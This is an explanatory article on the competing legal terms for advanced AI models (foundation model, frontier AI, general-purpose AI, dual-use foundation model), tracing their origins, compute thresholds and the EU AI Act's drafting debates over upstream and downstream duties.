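# Frontier, foundation, general-purpose and dual-use: the rival regulatory terms for advanced AI models

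## What a regulatory term for AI models has to do

Over the past few years several governments have written rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, the large neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, without agreeing on what to call them. British officials used "frontier AI". The European Union (EU) legislated for "general-purpose AI models" and put heavier duties on those "with systemic risk". The Biden administration wrote of "dual-use foundation models", taking "foundation models" from researchers at Stanford University, and Chinese regulators wrote of "generative AI" and "large models". The terms overlap a good deal, and people often use them interchangeably, but lawyers can't because each term has its own test of which models it covers. A company whose model meets one test may have no duties under another.

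### One model under many products

An AI model is a trained network. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and an architecture that determines how a computer combines them. To train it, developers run data through the network and keep adjusting the parameters until the outputs improve. Training at the largest scale takes far more capital than most firms have, so most firms build on a model that somebody else trained. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes the common process, in which a developer trains a base model on a large general dataset and another firm then trains it a little further on specialised data. This further training is called fine-tuning. A firm might, for instance, fine-tune a model on hospital data to build an app that summarises visits to the doctor. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of two firms that fine-tuned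 models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on their own legal data.

The vocabulary for these arrangements comes from manufacturing. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call a firm upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and they call the recipient downstream. They used software to search more than 13,000 public documents for such links and, after filtering, obtained a network of 4,520 organisations. In this network, OpenAI's models reach Microsoft, IBM and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. IBM rents them when a client's application needs a larger model, and ByteDance gets them through a licence with Microsoft's cloud business. A firm can hold several positions at once, as OpenAI does by conducting research, supplying models to others and running its own chatbot. The network is densest around the big model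 developers because the search started from 36 of them, and it omits private deals, so the real one is presumably larger. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) puts the number of downstream developers in the thousands. It also cites a count of over 900,000 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, many of them apparently altered versions of earlier ones.

A regulator can set rules for the upstream developer of a model or for the downstream firms that use it. Rules for the developer can deal with a flaw once, before thousands of products inherit it, but the developer can't foresee everything its customers will do. Rules for downstream firms address the actual use, but they require supervising a great many companies, most of which did not train the model and know little about how it works. Most of the rival terms come from people who wanted to regulate upstream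 developers. China's "generative AI service" is the main exception.

### Models and systems, providers and deployers

*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook for people who draft legislation, distinguishes models such as GPT-4 from the systems around them, such as ChatGPT. These systems add safety filters, software that routes requests between models, and other parts.

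In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found many definitions of an AI system, far fewer of a model, and little agreement on the boundary between the two. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, while a system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that ties the parts together. Under these definitions, the system prompt (the standing instructions a company places before every conversation) and any database the product consults for facts are part of the system. A small block of extra parameters that a firm trains and attaches to the network is part of the model.

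EU legislators distinguished models from systems in much the same way. Under a recital of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The European Commission, the EU's executive, typically regards an AI agent as a system because it will usually have some kind of interface.

Courts and regulators have already had to deal with the difference between a model and the product built on it. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion chatbot, of producing obscene materials for profit. As Sun and colleagues recount, the developers had built the app on another company's language model and argued that the capacity for sexual content came with that model. The court looked at the system prompts, safety settings and interaction design they had added, and held them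 responsible for the system. They have appealed. Italy's data protection authority faced the opposite difficulty in 2023, when it restricted the ChatGPT service partly over personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures and user rights, but changes to a service don't remove anything from the parameters of a model that has already been trained.

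Companies' own usage does little to clarify the difference between a model and a system. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 but has used "System Card" since GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes product-level safety filtering.

A law needs terms for the people and companies involved as well as for the technology. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text of the AI Act, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a software company builds a contract-checking tool on an OpenAI model and sells it to a law firm, OpenAI is the provider of the model, the software company is the provider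 of a system (a "downstream provider" in the Act's vocabulary), and the law firm is a deployer. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is neither a provider nor a deployer.

### Training compute

Legislators who want to single out the largest models need something to measure, and most have settled on training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one step of arithmetic on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. (FLOP here is a total. The similar-looking FLOPS is a speed, operations per second, and describes hardware.) For today's language models researchers use a rule of thumb:

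FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. As each token passes through the network, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. The training program then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more operations per parameter and brings the total to 6.

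Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 10 trillion tokens of text (10^13) takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 60 times the 10^23 FLOP above which a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It is below the 10^25 FLOP above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, but training the same network on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than that threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, nearly seventeen times the compute used in the 10-trillion-token example.

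The measure is attractive because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data into one number, which a provider can estimate fairly easily. A developer also chooses both quantities, so it can work out before training starts whether it will cross a threshold. But the number leaves out a great deal. A network with 200 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens gets the same 6 × 10^24, even if most of its training text is of poor quality. The European Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and critics of the measure go much further.

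### What a definition does in law

Computer scientists' definitions of AI don't settle how regulators should define it, because those definitions serve a different purpose. Matthijs Maas's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a 2023 Institute for Law & AI review of 101 definitions for 69 terms, distinguishes three purposes for defining AI. People who define AI in order to build it need to agree on what belongs to their field and where it is heading. People who study its effects on the world look at the technology from outside, along with its makers, inputs and uses. Regulators need a description that a legal duty can attach to. Its boundary has to be clearer than researchers need, because a company must be able to tell whether it has to report to a government agency.

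A statutory definition determines who the law covers, what triggers their duties and how far an agency's power extends. In the EU, for example, the rules cover providers that place a general-purpose AI model on the market. If a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, it is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. Only the European Commission can enforce these duties, because they apply to general-purpose AI models.

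Maas warns that a word like "frontier" in a statute may not end up meaning what specialists intended, because judges in many jurisdictions read legal terms by their ordinary meaning. In the United States, the wording of statutes has also mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended the doctrine under which judges deferred to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Cavello and colleagues conclude that legislators can no longer leave the difficult parts of a definition to agencies. The EU has kept more flexibility because the Commission put its 10^23 figure in guidelines, which do not bind providers and which it can revise without new legislation.

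The legal scholar Jonas Schuett, whose list Maas adopts, says a good definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Others would add that a developer should be able to tell in advance whether a given model will qualify. These requirements conflict. A fixed numerical threshold, for example, is precise and lets developers know well in advance, but it is very inflexible.

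That inflexibility leads to what Maas discusses as "governance misspecification". Legislators often can't directly regulate the thing they worry about, so they regulate a proxy, something identifiable that tends to accompany it. If they misunderstood the technology, or if the technology changes, the law stays tied to a proxy that doesn't match its aim. His clearest example is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Its drafters wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space and banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a bombardment system that could send nuclear weapons through space without, strictly, putting them into orbit, which defeated the treaty's purpose without breaching its wording. American export controls on "high-performance computers" failed more slowly in the 1990s, as ordinary machines kept overtaking the threshold. A compute threshold for AI models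 is the same kind of proxy.

### Five properties a term can pick out

Compute is therefore a proxy, and the question for each rival term is what compute is a proxy for. There are five main candidates.

A term can pick out a model's position in the supply chain, as "foundation model" does for models that other firms build on. Such a model matters because its faults can pass into the products built on it, even if the model is not especially strong or dangerous. A term can instead pick out the range of tasks a model performs, as "general-purpose" does. That range is a property of the model, regardless of who uses it, but somebody has to decide how many tasks are enough. The European Commission judged a precise list of tasks infeasible and used compute and type of output instead.

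The term "frontier" classifies models by their capability relative to other models, so a model can leave the category without changing if a competitor releases a better one. This works well for a government most worried about the newest and least understood models, but less well for one worried about a particular danger, because an older model can still do everything it could before.

Potential for harm is closest to what most legislators have in mind. The Biden order's definition of a dual-use foundation model gave as one example a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical or biological weapons. Potential for harm is also the hardest property to check, because it requires tests that mostly happen after the money for training has been spent, and a test that finds no danger may have missed it. Anyone can see whether a product makes text, images, audio or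 video. The term "generative AI" is based on this kind of output, so it covers both a modest image generator and the strongest chatbot but excludes a weather-forecasting model of any size.

Most legal terms combine these properties. The EU's systemic-risk category, for example, refers both to harm and to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. The table lists the main property each term relies on and the year the term appeared in the form shown.

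| Term | Jurisdiction or origin | Year | Leading property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Stanford University, United States (academic) | 2021 | Position in the supply chain |
| Frontier AI | United Kingdom (policy) | 2023 | Capability relative to other models |
| Generative AI service | China | 2023 | Kind of output |
| Dual-use foundation model | United States, Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | 2023 | Potential for harm |
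| General-purpose AI model | European Union | 2024 | Range of tasks |
| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | European Union | 2024 | Capability relative to other models |
| Frontier model | California | 2025 | Capability relative to other models, by way of compute |
| Covered frontier model | United States, executive order of June 2026 | 2026 | Potential for harm |

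## Foundation model: a name for models that others build on

The term "foundation model" dates from August 2021, when Stanford University opened its Center for Research on Foundation Models and more than a hundred of its researchers and students published a 212-page report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021). The report described how AI developers had largely stopped building a separate model for each language task. Instead, they trained one large model and adapted it to many tasks, so many products now depended on a few models.

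The group wanted a say in how these models developed because companies had taken the lead in the field and academics had trouble even reproducing their work. In an interview with Potts and Yu (2022), *Podcast episode*, Rishi Bommasani, the report's lead author, recalled that some Stanford researchers set out in the winter of 2020–21 to build their own version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. As a warm-up, they tried to copy its much smaller predecessor, GPT-2. That took six or seven months, and some training runs collapsed at 355 million parameters, about a five-hundredth of GPT-3's size, for reasons the published papers hardly mentioned. Stanford HAI complained in its announcement of the new centre, *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)*, that developers often don't release the data and code outsiders would need to repeat their training.

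### The definition

"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" defines a foundation model as one "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt, for example by fine-tuning, to "a wide range of downstream tasks". In self-supervision, the training program makes exercises from raw data, so nobody has to label the data by hand. Google's 2018 language model BERT, for example, learned by guessing words removed from sentences, such as the gap in "I like ___ sprouts". Labelling is expensive and raw text is plentiful, so this method let developers train on far more data than before. Because it includes the word "generally", the definition also allows for models trained in other ways.

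Bommasani and colleagues gave BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from images paired with text, as examples. They set no figure for how broad the data must be or how wide the range of tasks. The definition also requires that people could adapt the model, but a model still qualifies if nobody has built on it yet. They described neural networks and self-supervision as decades old, and saw the change in the scale of the models and the number of uses for each one.

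### Emergence and homogenisation

"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" sums up the importance of these models in two words, "emergence" and "homogenisation". Emergence means that a system's behaviour arises from training without anyone designing it. Homogenisation means that more and more applications rely on the same methods, and eventually on the same models.

Both had been growing for thirty years. In the machine learning of the 1990s, programmers stopped writing instructions for a task and let an algorithm infer how to do it from examples. One general algorithm could then serve many applications, although experts still had to choose by hand which features of a sentence or image it used. With deep learning, from about 2010, networks learned those features themselves, and developers reused the same network design for many purposes. From the end of 2018 they reused the trained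 model itself. By 2021 nearly all the best language-processing models were adaptations of BERT or a few other models. Emergence had also increased. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2, and it could take on a new task from a written description alone, an ability that its developers had neither specifically trained for nor expected.

Homogenisation means that a flaw in one model can affect every product built on it. The linguist Allyson Ettinger found that BERT correctly completed "A robin is a" with "bird", but gave the same answer after "A robin is not a". Suppose that a hospital supplier fine-tunes BERT to pick out allergies from patients' notes, and a legal publisher fine-tunes it to find what a lease allows. Both start from the same parameters, with the same difficulty handling "not". The hospital product might then list penicillin as an allergy for a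 patient who is "not allergic to penicillin", and the legal product might report that a tenant is free to sublet when the lease forbids it. Neither firm introduced the error, and neither will notice it if its test examples contain few negated sentences. The firms also have no reason to share their test results with each other.

Bommasani and colleagues overstated the problem when they wrote that flaws are "blindly inherited by all adapted models". A firm with plenty of negated sentences in its own data may well train a flaw in handling negation out of its copy. But it has to know about the flaw first, and emergence makes that hard, because nobody has a full list of what the base model can and can't do. Bommasani and colleagues therefore called aggressive homogenisation "risky business". Google's search engine, with 4 billion users by their account, already used BERT as one of its signals.

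Homogenisation strengthens the case for regulators to put duties on the upstream developer, but emergence limits what those duties can achieve, since even the developer doesn't know everything the model can do. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, agreed that the report had picked out the two most important themes but thought it hadn't followed them to their logical conclusions.

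### Choosing the name

The Stanford group found fault with the existing terms. "Language model" was too narrow, since researchers were applying the same approach to images, speech, proteins and molecules. "Self-supervised model" described only a training method. "Pretrained model" suggested that everything noteworthy happened after the first round of training. The group also considered "general-purpose model" and "multi-purpose model", but rejected both because neither conveys that such a model is unfinished and needs adapting. The EU later preferred "general-purpose". The group's objection to that term is also somewhat weaker now, because companies offer these models directly to the public as chatbots, as well as to other firms to build on.

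*Reflections on Foundation Models* (Bommasani and Liang, 2021) recounts that the centre then considered a long list of alternatives, including "base model", "platform model", "inframodel" and "pluripotent model". After several weeks of debate and a tournament between the names in which everyone at the centre had a say, they settled on "foundation model", though it was not everyone's favourite.

The group chose "foundation" for two reasons. A foundation comes first and is useless until somebody builds on it, which describes the model's role. A foundation also has to be sound, and the group wanted a word that would remind developers to build carefully and let others inspect the result. They avoided "foundational", which many people have since used anyway, because they thought it implied that the models supply the basic principles of AI. They pointed out that people speak of shaky foundations,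 but nobody calls a thing "shaky and foundational".

### The objections of 2021

The name drew more criticism than the definition. At the centre's first workshop, a few days after the launch, the Berkeley computer-vision researcher Jitendra Malik called the models "castles in the air". In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, Malik (2021) said that he liked the idea of training a big generic model and then fine-tuning it, and that his own group had done much the same for object detection in 2014. But he objected to the suggestion that language models could be the foundation of AI research as a whole, a claim once made for logic and for expert systems. He argued that intelligence develops through perceiving and acting in a physical world, and that a model trained only on text lacks that grounding, however useful it may be. He also thought that big companies could sensibly invest in language models,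 but that universities should pursue a range of approaches.

Bommasani and Liang replied that foundation models needn't be confined to text. The model CLIP had been trained on images with text, and MERLOT on YouTube videos with transcribed speech. This answers only part of the objection, because a model trained on videos still doesn't act on anything. Their better reply was that the word "foundation" describes what the model does for the products built on it, and that they had never claimed such models were the foundation of AI. A legislator can accept that reply without taking a position on the nature of intelligence, since firms build on the models either way.

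In *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (2021), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that the models weren't foundations even in the ordinary engineering sense. Programmers can build a word processor on an operating system because it stores and retrieves files with "essentially perfect reliability", which the models of 2021 didn't offer. One model mistook an apple for an iPod because somebody had stuck a piece of paper saying "iPod" on it. When Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who pours a little grape juice into some cranberry juice, it continued with the person drinking the mixture and dying. They listed seven things that a real foundation for AI would need, including common sense, a running record of the state of the world and an ability to reason about human values. They also quoted the Stanford researchers' admission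 that they didn't fully understand the quality of the foundation, and asked why, in that case, anybody would call it a foundation.

Some of Marcus and Davis's evidence is now out of date. They wrote that such models had no natural way to use a database, but by 2023 ChatGPT was querying other companies' servers through plug-ins. In the same year GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense inference. Their point about reliability doesn't depend on those examples, however, and the Stanford group largely conceded it. Percy Liang, the centre's director, said in Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021) that "in fact, they are shaky foundations". He described the idea of a model as the bedrock of AI systems as "aspirational" in Tech Monitor's *Foundation models may be future of AI. They're also deeply flawed*. The name therefore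 combined a description, that others build on these models, with a hope that the models would be reliable. Marcus and Davis showed that the hope was unfulfilled in 2021, but the description was accurate, and regulators adopted it.

Other critics saw the name as branding. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech called it a "brilliant … PR stunt" because it assumed that any future AI would include these models. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told Tech Brew that large language models already had a name and that the new one would separate them from existing criticism. In December 2020 Google had fired Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Whittaker said that anyone who searched for "foundation model" would not find that history. The linguist Emily Bender asked whether "Don't" was a possible answer to the workshop's questions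 about how to develop and use the models. She also feared that Stanford's enthusiasm would draw resources away from other kinds of research.

Bommasani and Liang accepted that a new term might obscure older criticism. They replied that language models were only one kind of foundation model, and that the new name gave the criticism more weight, because a bias matters more in a model that thousands of products rely on. They also denied that the current course of development was inevitable. They were right that the group had not merely renamed language models, although they admitted that the best-known examples were all language models. Tech Brew had to correct an article that treated the two terms as the same. Bender's question is harder to answer, because a term that defines a model by what others can build on it directs attention to how they should build rather than whether they should.

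### A competition authority's use of the term

That emphasis suited the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law in Britain. The CMA opened the review behind its *AI Foundation Models* (2023) in May 2023, shortly after the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models. Officials took their definition from the Stanford report, changing only "broad data" to "vast amounts of data". They examined whether a few companies might come to control something that every other company needed, and left artificial general intelligence and the wider problem of aligning AI with human aims to others.

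A model's position in the supply chain matters most for that question. The CMA's full report of September 2023 separated the upstream business of developing and supplying foundation models from the downstream markets where firms use them. Microsoft's search engine Bing, the language-learning app Duolingo and a chatbot inside Snapchat all ran on OpenAI's models. The difference in cost between building a model and adapting one keeps most firms dependent on somebody else's. The report cites Boston Consulting Group estimates from March 2023 that creating a new cutting-edge model would cost $50 million to $90 million or more. Fine-tuning an existing model on a firm's own complex data would cost $1 million to $10 million or more, and a lighter adaptation to a related task would cost $10,000 to $100,000.

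Depending on another firm's model isn't harmful in itself. The CMA found that downstream firms could choose among many models and switch fairly easily, and it regarded this as one of the main things keeping the market competitive. It was more worried about the effects if a developer that also sells its own products restricted its rivals' access. Firms that fine-tune a model are somewhat more tied to it than firms that rent one unmodified because, the CMA heard, they face the same technical costs again whenever they move to a newer version. This also slows the repair of inherited flaws, since products built on the old version may keep an error after the developer has corrected it in the base model.

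The authority kept to the same concerns in its April 2024 update. According to Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models*, it named three risks: that firms controlling critical inputs would withhold them, that powerful incumbents would distort the choice of models in their own markets, and that partnerships between leading companies would extend their existing power. All three are about market power, so a model could raise them even if it couldn't help anyone build a weapon.

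### Neither danger nor rank

The CMA's 2023 report includes a list of 160 foundation models that officials compiled from Stanford research. The list ranges from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and includes music generators, DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold2 and an OpenAI classifier that detects toxic text. The last two are an odd fit for a definition that requires a wide range of tasks. The CMA did not try to identify the leading models because it found no systematic information on users, usage or revenue. This hardly matters for a market survey, but a safety law that put the same duties on all 160 models would cover many harmless research projects.

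A law covering only foundation models would also miss some models that might worry a legislator. A model trained on one narrow kind of data for one purpose is not a foundation model, however well it does that job. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) compares two models on image segmentation, which means dividing a picture into the objects it contains and has uses from assessing damaged buildings to military targeting. On a standard test, UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, outperformed Google's PaliGemma, a broader model with 3 billion parameters, by 81.7 to 73.4.

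People who wanted to regulate models by danger or rank have therefore tended to keep "foundation model" as the broad class and add conditions to it. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, quotes an influential definition from the same year under which frontier models are "highly capable foundation models that could possess dangerous capabilities". In the United States, Executive Order 14110 put "dual-use" in front of the term and added tests of size and potential harm, while California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model above a compute threshold. Limiting these definitions to foundation models excludes large but specialised systems, and the added conditions exclude weak or harmless models. The European Parliament also used "foundation model" in its 2023 draft of the AI Act, before the EU settled on "general-purpose AI model". Schuett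 notes that many people treat those two terms as synonyms, despite their different emphases.

A narrower category defined this way is only as clear as the broad one. Gupta and colleagues complain that people now apply "foundation model" to any model trained on what they consider a lot of data. Official documents that mention large amounts of data rarely say how much is enough, which leaves companies room to argue that they are exempt. Stanford's own usage has also drifted. The glossary entry in Stanford HAI's *What are Foundation Models?* now stresses scale, "typically billions of parameters", as well as the model's role as a base. OpenAI's first GPT model, which the CMA counted among the early foundation models, had 117 million parameters. A compute threshold makes this vagueness matter less in practice, because few models large enough to cross one are trained on narrow data. But the developer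 of a very large scientific model could still reasonably dispute whether the law applies.

In *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Sangchul Park (2023) proposes that legislators regulate the learning and deployment phases of AI models separately, without defining foundation or general-purpose models at all. Rules for learning would deal mainly with copyright, data mining and personal data. Rules for deployment would depend on the task. They would aim for safety in autonomous machines, for instance, and for fairness and explainability in systems that allocate benefits or jobs. The Stanford researchers had admitted that it is easier to reason about a specific product and its users than about a model with countless unforeseen uses. But Park's scheme gives up much of the advantage of acting upstream, because the hospital supplier and the legal publisher using BERT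 would each have to discover its trouble with "not" for themselves.

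## General-purpose AI: how the European Union settled on the term

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, it sorted AI systems by their "intended purpose", meaning the use their provider stated. It proposed to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and to put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. For chatbots and some other systems, the only duty would be to make clear to people that they were dealing with a machine. Most AI would carry no new duties.

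Regulating AI by its stated purpose suits a program that marks exams, but not a language model that can also write recipes and translate contracts, because the provider has no single purpose to state. Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell (2025), in *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act*, describes the effect on the Commission's scheme as a "fracture". Legislators could leave such a model unregulated until somebody gave it a purpose, or regulate its developer on some other basis. Over the next two and a half years they tried both, and the wording changed each time.

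### An exemption

The Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states negotiate legislation, dealt with the problem first. In November 2021 Slovenia held the Council's presidency, which rotates every six months. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the recital that brought "general purpose AI systems" into the draft AI Act. The Slovenian drafters described these as systems "able to perform generally applicable functions". Their examples included translating, answering questions, recognising speech or images, and generating video or audio. Such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", so supplying one would trigger no duties under the draft, although the AI Act now uses the term to regulate models.

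The Slovenian Article 52a would place the duties on whoever gave a general-purpose system a purpose. Anyone who sold or used such a system for something the Act regulated would count as its provider, as would anyone who built it into a regulated product, "with or without modifying it".

A ten-person company might build a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a large developer's language model. Hiring is a high-risk use, so under the Slovenian text the company would have had to document how the system worked and answer for its accuracy, its security and the quality of its training data. But the company would never have seen that data. If the model ranked women lower because of patterns in the data, the company might discover the bias by testing and reduce it by fine-tuning. Only the developer could examine the cause and retrain the model, yet it would have had no obligations under the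 Act.

This downstream burden was the main argument for putting duties on developers. The argument applies whenever the party with the legal duty lacks the access needed to carry it out.

### Duties for the provider

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the Slovenian approach. Its text of 13 May 2022, in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), deleted Article 52a, citing "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain". It defined a general-purpose AI system as one "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions" and gave much the same examples as before. If such a system might be used as a high-risk system or as part of one, its provider would have to meet many of the high-risk requirements before putting it on the market.

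Because general-purpose systems had no specific intended purpose, the French drafters told providers to read "intended purpose" in the high-risk requirements as the system's "possible use" as a high-risk system. The provider would have to manage risks, check its training data, write technical documentation, and ensure accuracy and cybersecurity. It would also have to give downstream companies the information they needed to comply. The drafters left out human oversight, which depends mostly on the finished product and the people using it. This division was sensible because it gave each party the duties it was best placed to perform.

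Two exceptions undid much of this. Micro, small and medium-sized providers had no duties under the new article, and a larger provider could avoid them by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions. The provider had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion was invalid if it had sufficient reason to expect misuse. Still, if a developer wrote "not for use in hiring" and the ten-person company went ahead anyway, the company would again have to comply without the developer's help.

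In a statement of April 2023, a group of researchers brought together by the AI Now Institute argued that developers of general-purpose AI should not be able to shed responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. They said these models carried risks of their own, which came from choices developers made about data and design long before any customer was involved. They concluded that regulators had to look at the whole life of the product as well as its final application.

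The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, also wanted the models covered, but it put more weight on future developments. In *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), it stressed that AI could progress very quickly and that the Act had to be ready for it. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that the institute later recommended including foundation models and generative AI in the category of general-purpose AI systems. AI Now's researchers were mostly concerned with harms that had already occurred. People could therefore support duties for providers without agreeing on which risks mattered most.

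Developers can't foresee every high-risk use, and Lenhart, Adams and colleagues point out that a developer who trained and tuned a separate model for each one would no longer be offering a general-purpose model. These are good reasons not to make developers responsible for everything, but much weaker reasons to exempt them from testing and documenting the model itself, which nobody else can do as well.

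The member states adopted their common position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) explains that "certain requirements for high-risk AI systems" would extend to general-purpose systems, but without "direct application". The Commission would first carry out a consultation and an impact assessment, then set out the details of providers' duties in an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation over which member states keep considerable control.

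### Many uses or many tasks

The early definitions had a more basic flaw, because the Council's drafters had confused tools that are useful in many places with tools that can do many things. A program that turns speech into text does one thing, but doctors, broadcasters and call centres all use it. The drafters had listed speech recognition as a "generally applicable function", so such a program could count as general-purpose AI, and a simple image classifier could too.

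*The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems* summarises a replacement definition, based on tasks, that Carlos Gutierrez and colleagues proposed. They objected that the official wording made it hard to tell general-purpose systems from the rest. Under their definition, a system would qualify if it could "accomplish or be adapted to accomplish a range of distinct tasks" and its developer had not "intentionally and specifically trained" it for some of them. This excludes the speech program, however many industries use it. It also excludes a product that merely bundles ten single-purpose programs, because developers trained each one for its own task.

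The proposal was deliberately neutral about how a system works. Gutierrez and colleagues meant it to cover the language models GPT-3 and BLOOM, the image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, and DeepMind's MuZero, which learned by trial and error to play board games and video games. Few legislators were probably thinking of game-playing systems. The condition about training is also hard to enforce, because a regulator would need to know what the developer had trained the system to do, and a developer might deliberately train one model for a thousand tasks. But the distinction between tasks and uses was right, and the final Act is also based on "distinct tasks". The Commission's 2025 guidelines give a speech transcription model as an example of one too narrow to be general-purpose, whatever its training compute.

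Others also found the wording too broad, but disagreed about how to fix it. *Regulating AI in Undefined Terms* describes a 2022 roundtable at which Alexandra Belias of DeepMind suggested adding criteria such as the range of tasks a model can perform. Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture preferred a term that AI researchers already used, such as "foundation models". Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face wanted regulators to classify systems by use and see where they fit into existing laws. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of the European Parliament Axel Voss, worried that everyone who contributed to an open-source model would become legally responsible for its effects.

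### The Parliament's foundation models

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, after ChatGPT had made the question urgent. It used the term "foundation model" and stayed close to Stanford's definition, but added that the model must be "designed for generality of output", as Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* shows. The Parliament kept "general purpose AI system" as a separate term for a system that people can use in, and adapt to, "a wide range of applications". Such a system could be "an implementation of a foundation model".

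The Council's text had covered only systems. The Parliament added the underlying model, which allowed it to put duties on the developer before anyone had turned the model into a product. Article 28b of the Parliament's text required developers of foundation models to look for foreseeable risks, test the models for performance, safety and cybersecurity, and document them for downstream companies. These duties applied even if nobody used the model for something high-risk. Gstrein and colleagues report that Zenner described this as a "holistic value chain" perspective. Developers would have to deal with a language bias, for example, early in development, whatever the final product.

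Developers whose foundation models went into generative AI also had to ensure that people knew they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), by the law firm Sidley, counted "generative" AI as a second new definition. Gstrein and colleagues more precisely deny that it was a separate legal category, since the Parliament regulated it as a use of foundation models.

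Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues compared the Commission, Council and Parliament texts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, and found a gap in this arrangement. Not all generative AI is based on a foundation model, so a duty that applies only to foundation models will miss some generative systems. They thought the Act hardly needed a separate concept of generative AI, because a definition of AI systems that lists "content" among the outputs already includes it. They recommended defining foundation models by their general-purpose capabilities, which regulators would establish with standardised evaluations. This would give more weight to a model's abilities than to the breadth of its training data.

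### The case for regulating the final use

Large developers and business associations wanted the Act to return to regulating uses of AI. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' organisations, complained that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". In September 2023, fifteen associations led by CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, urged negotiators to regulate only high-risk applications of general-purpose AI and foundation models, "and not … the underlying technology as such".

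Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) gives the fullest version of this argument. Google said that a system's safety and effect on fundamental rights depend on its specific use. The same model might draft birthday greetings in one product and assess asylum claims in another, and it would make little sense to regulate both in the same way. Google therefore wanted binding rules for general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications, with a separate code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. It also complained that nobody had identified a specific risk of general-purpose AI as such.

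Google was right that use matters, and the Act still regulates high-risk uses. But Google's proposal would have left the ten-person company with a binding duty and its supplier with a voluntary one. The complaint about a missing risk also fails against the AI Now group's argument, because a bias that passes from one model into hundreds of products is a specific risk that originates in the model. Google had an obvious interest in the outcome, although it also sells finished products and so would have carried some of the downstream duties itself.

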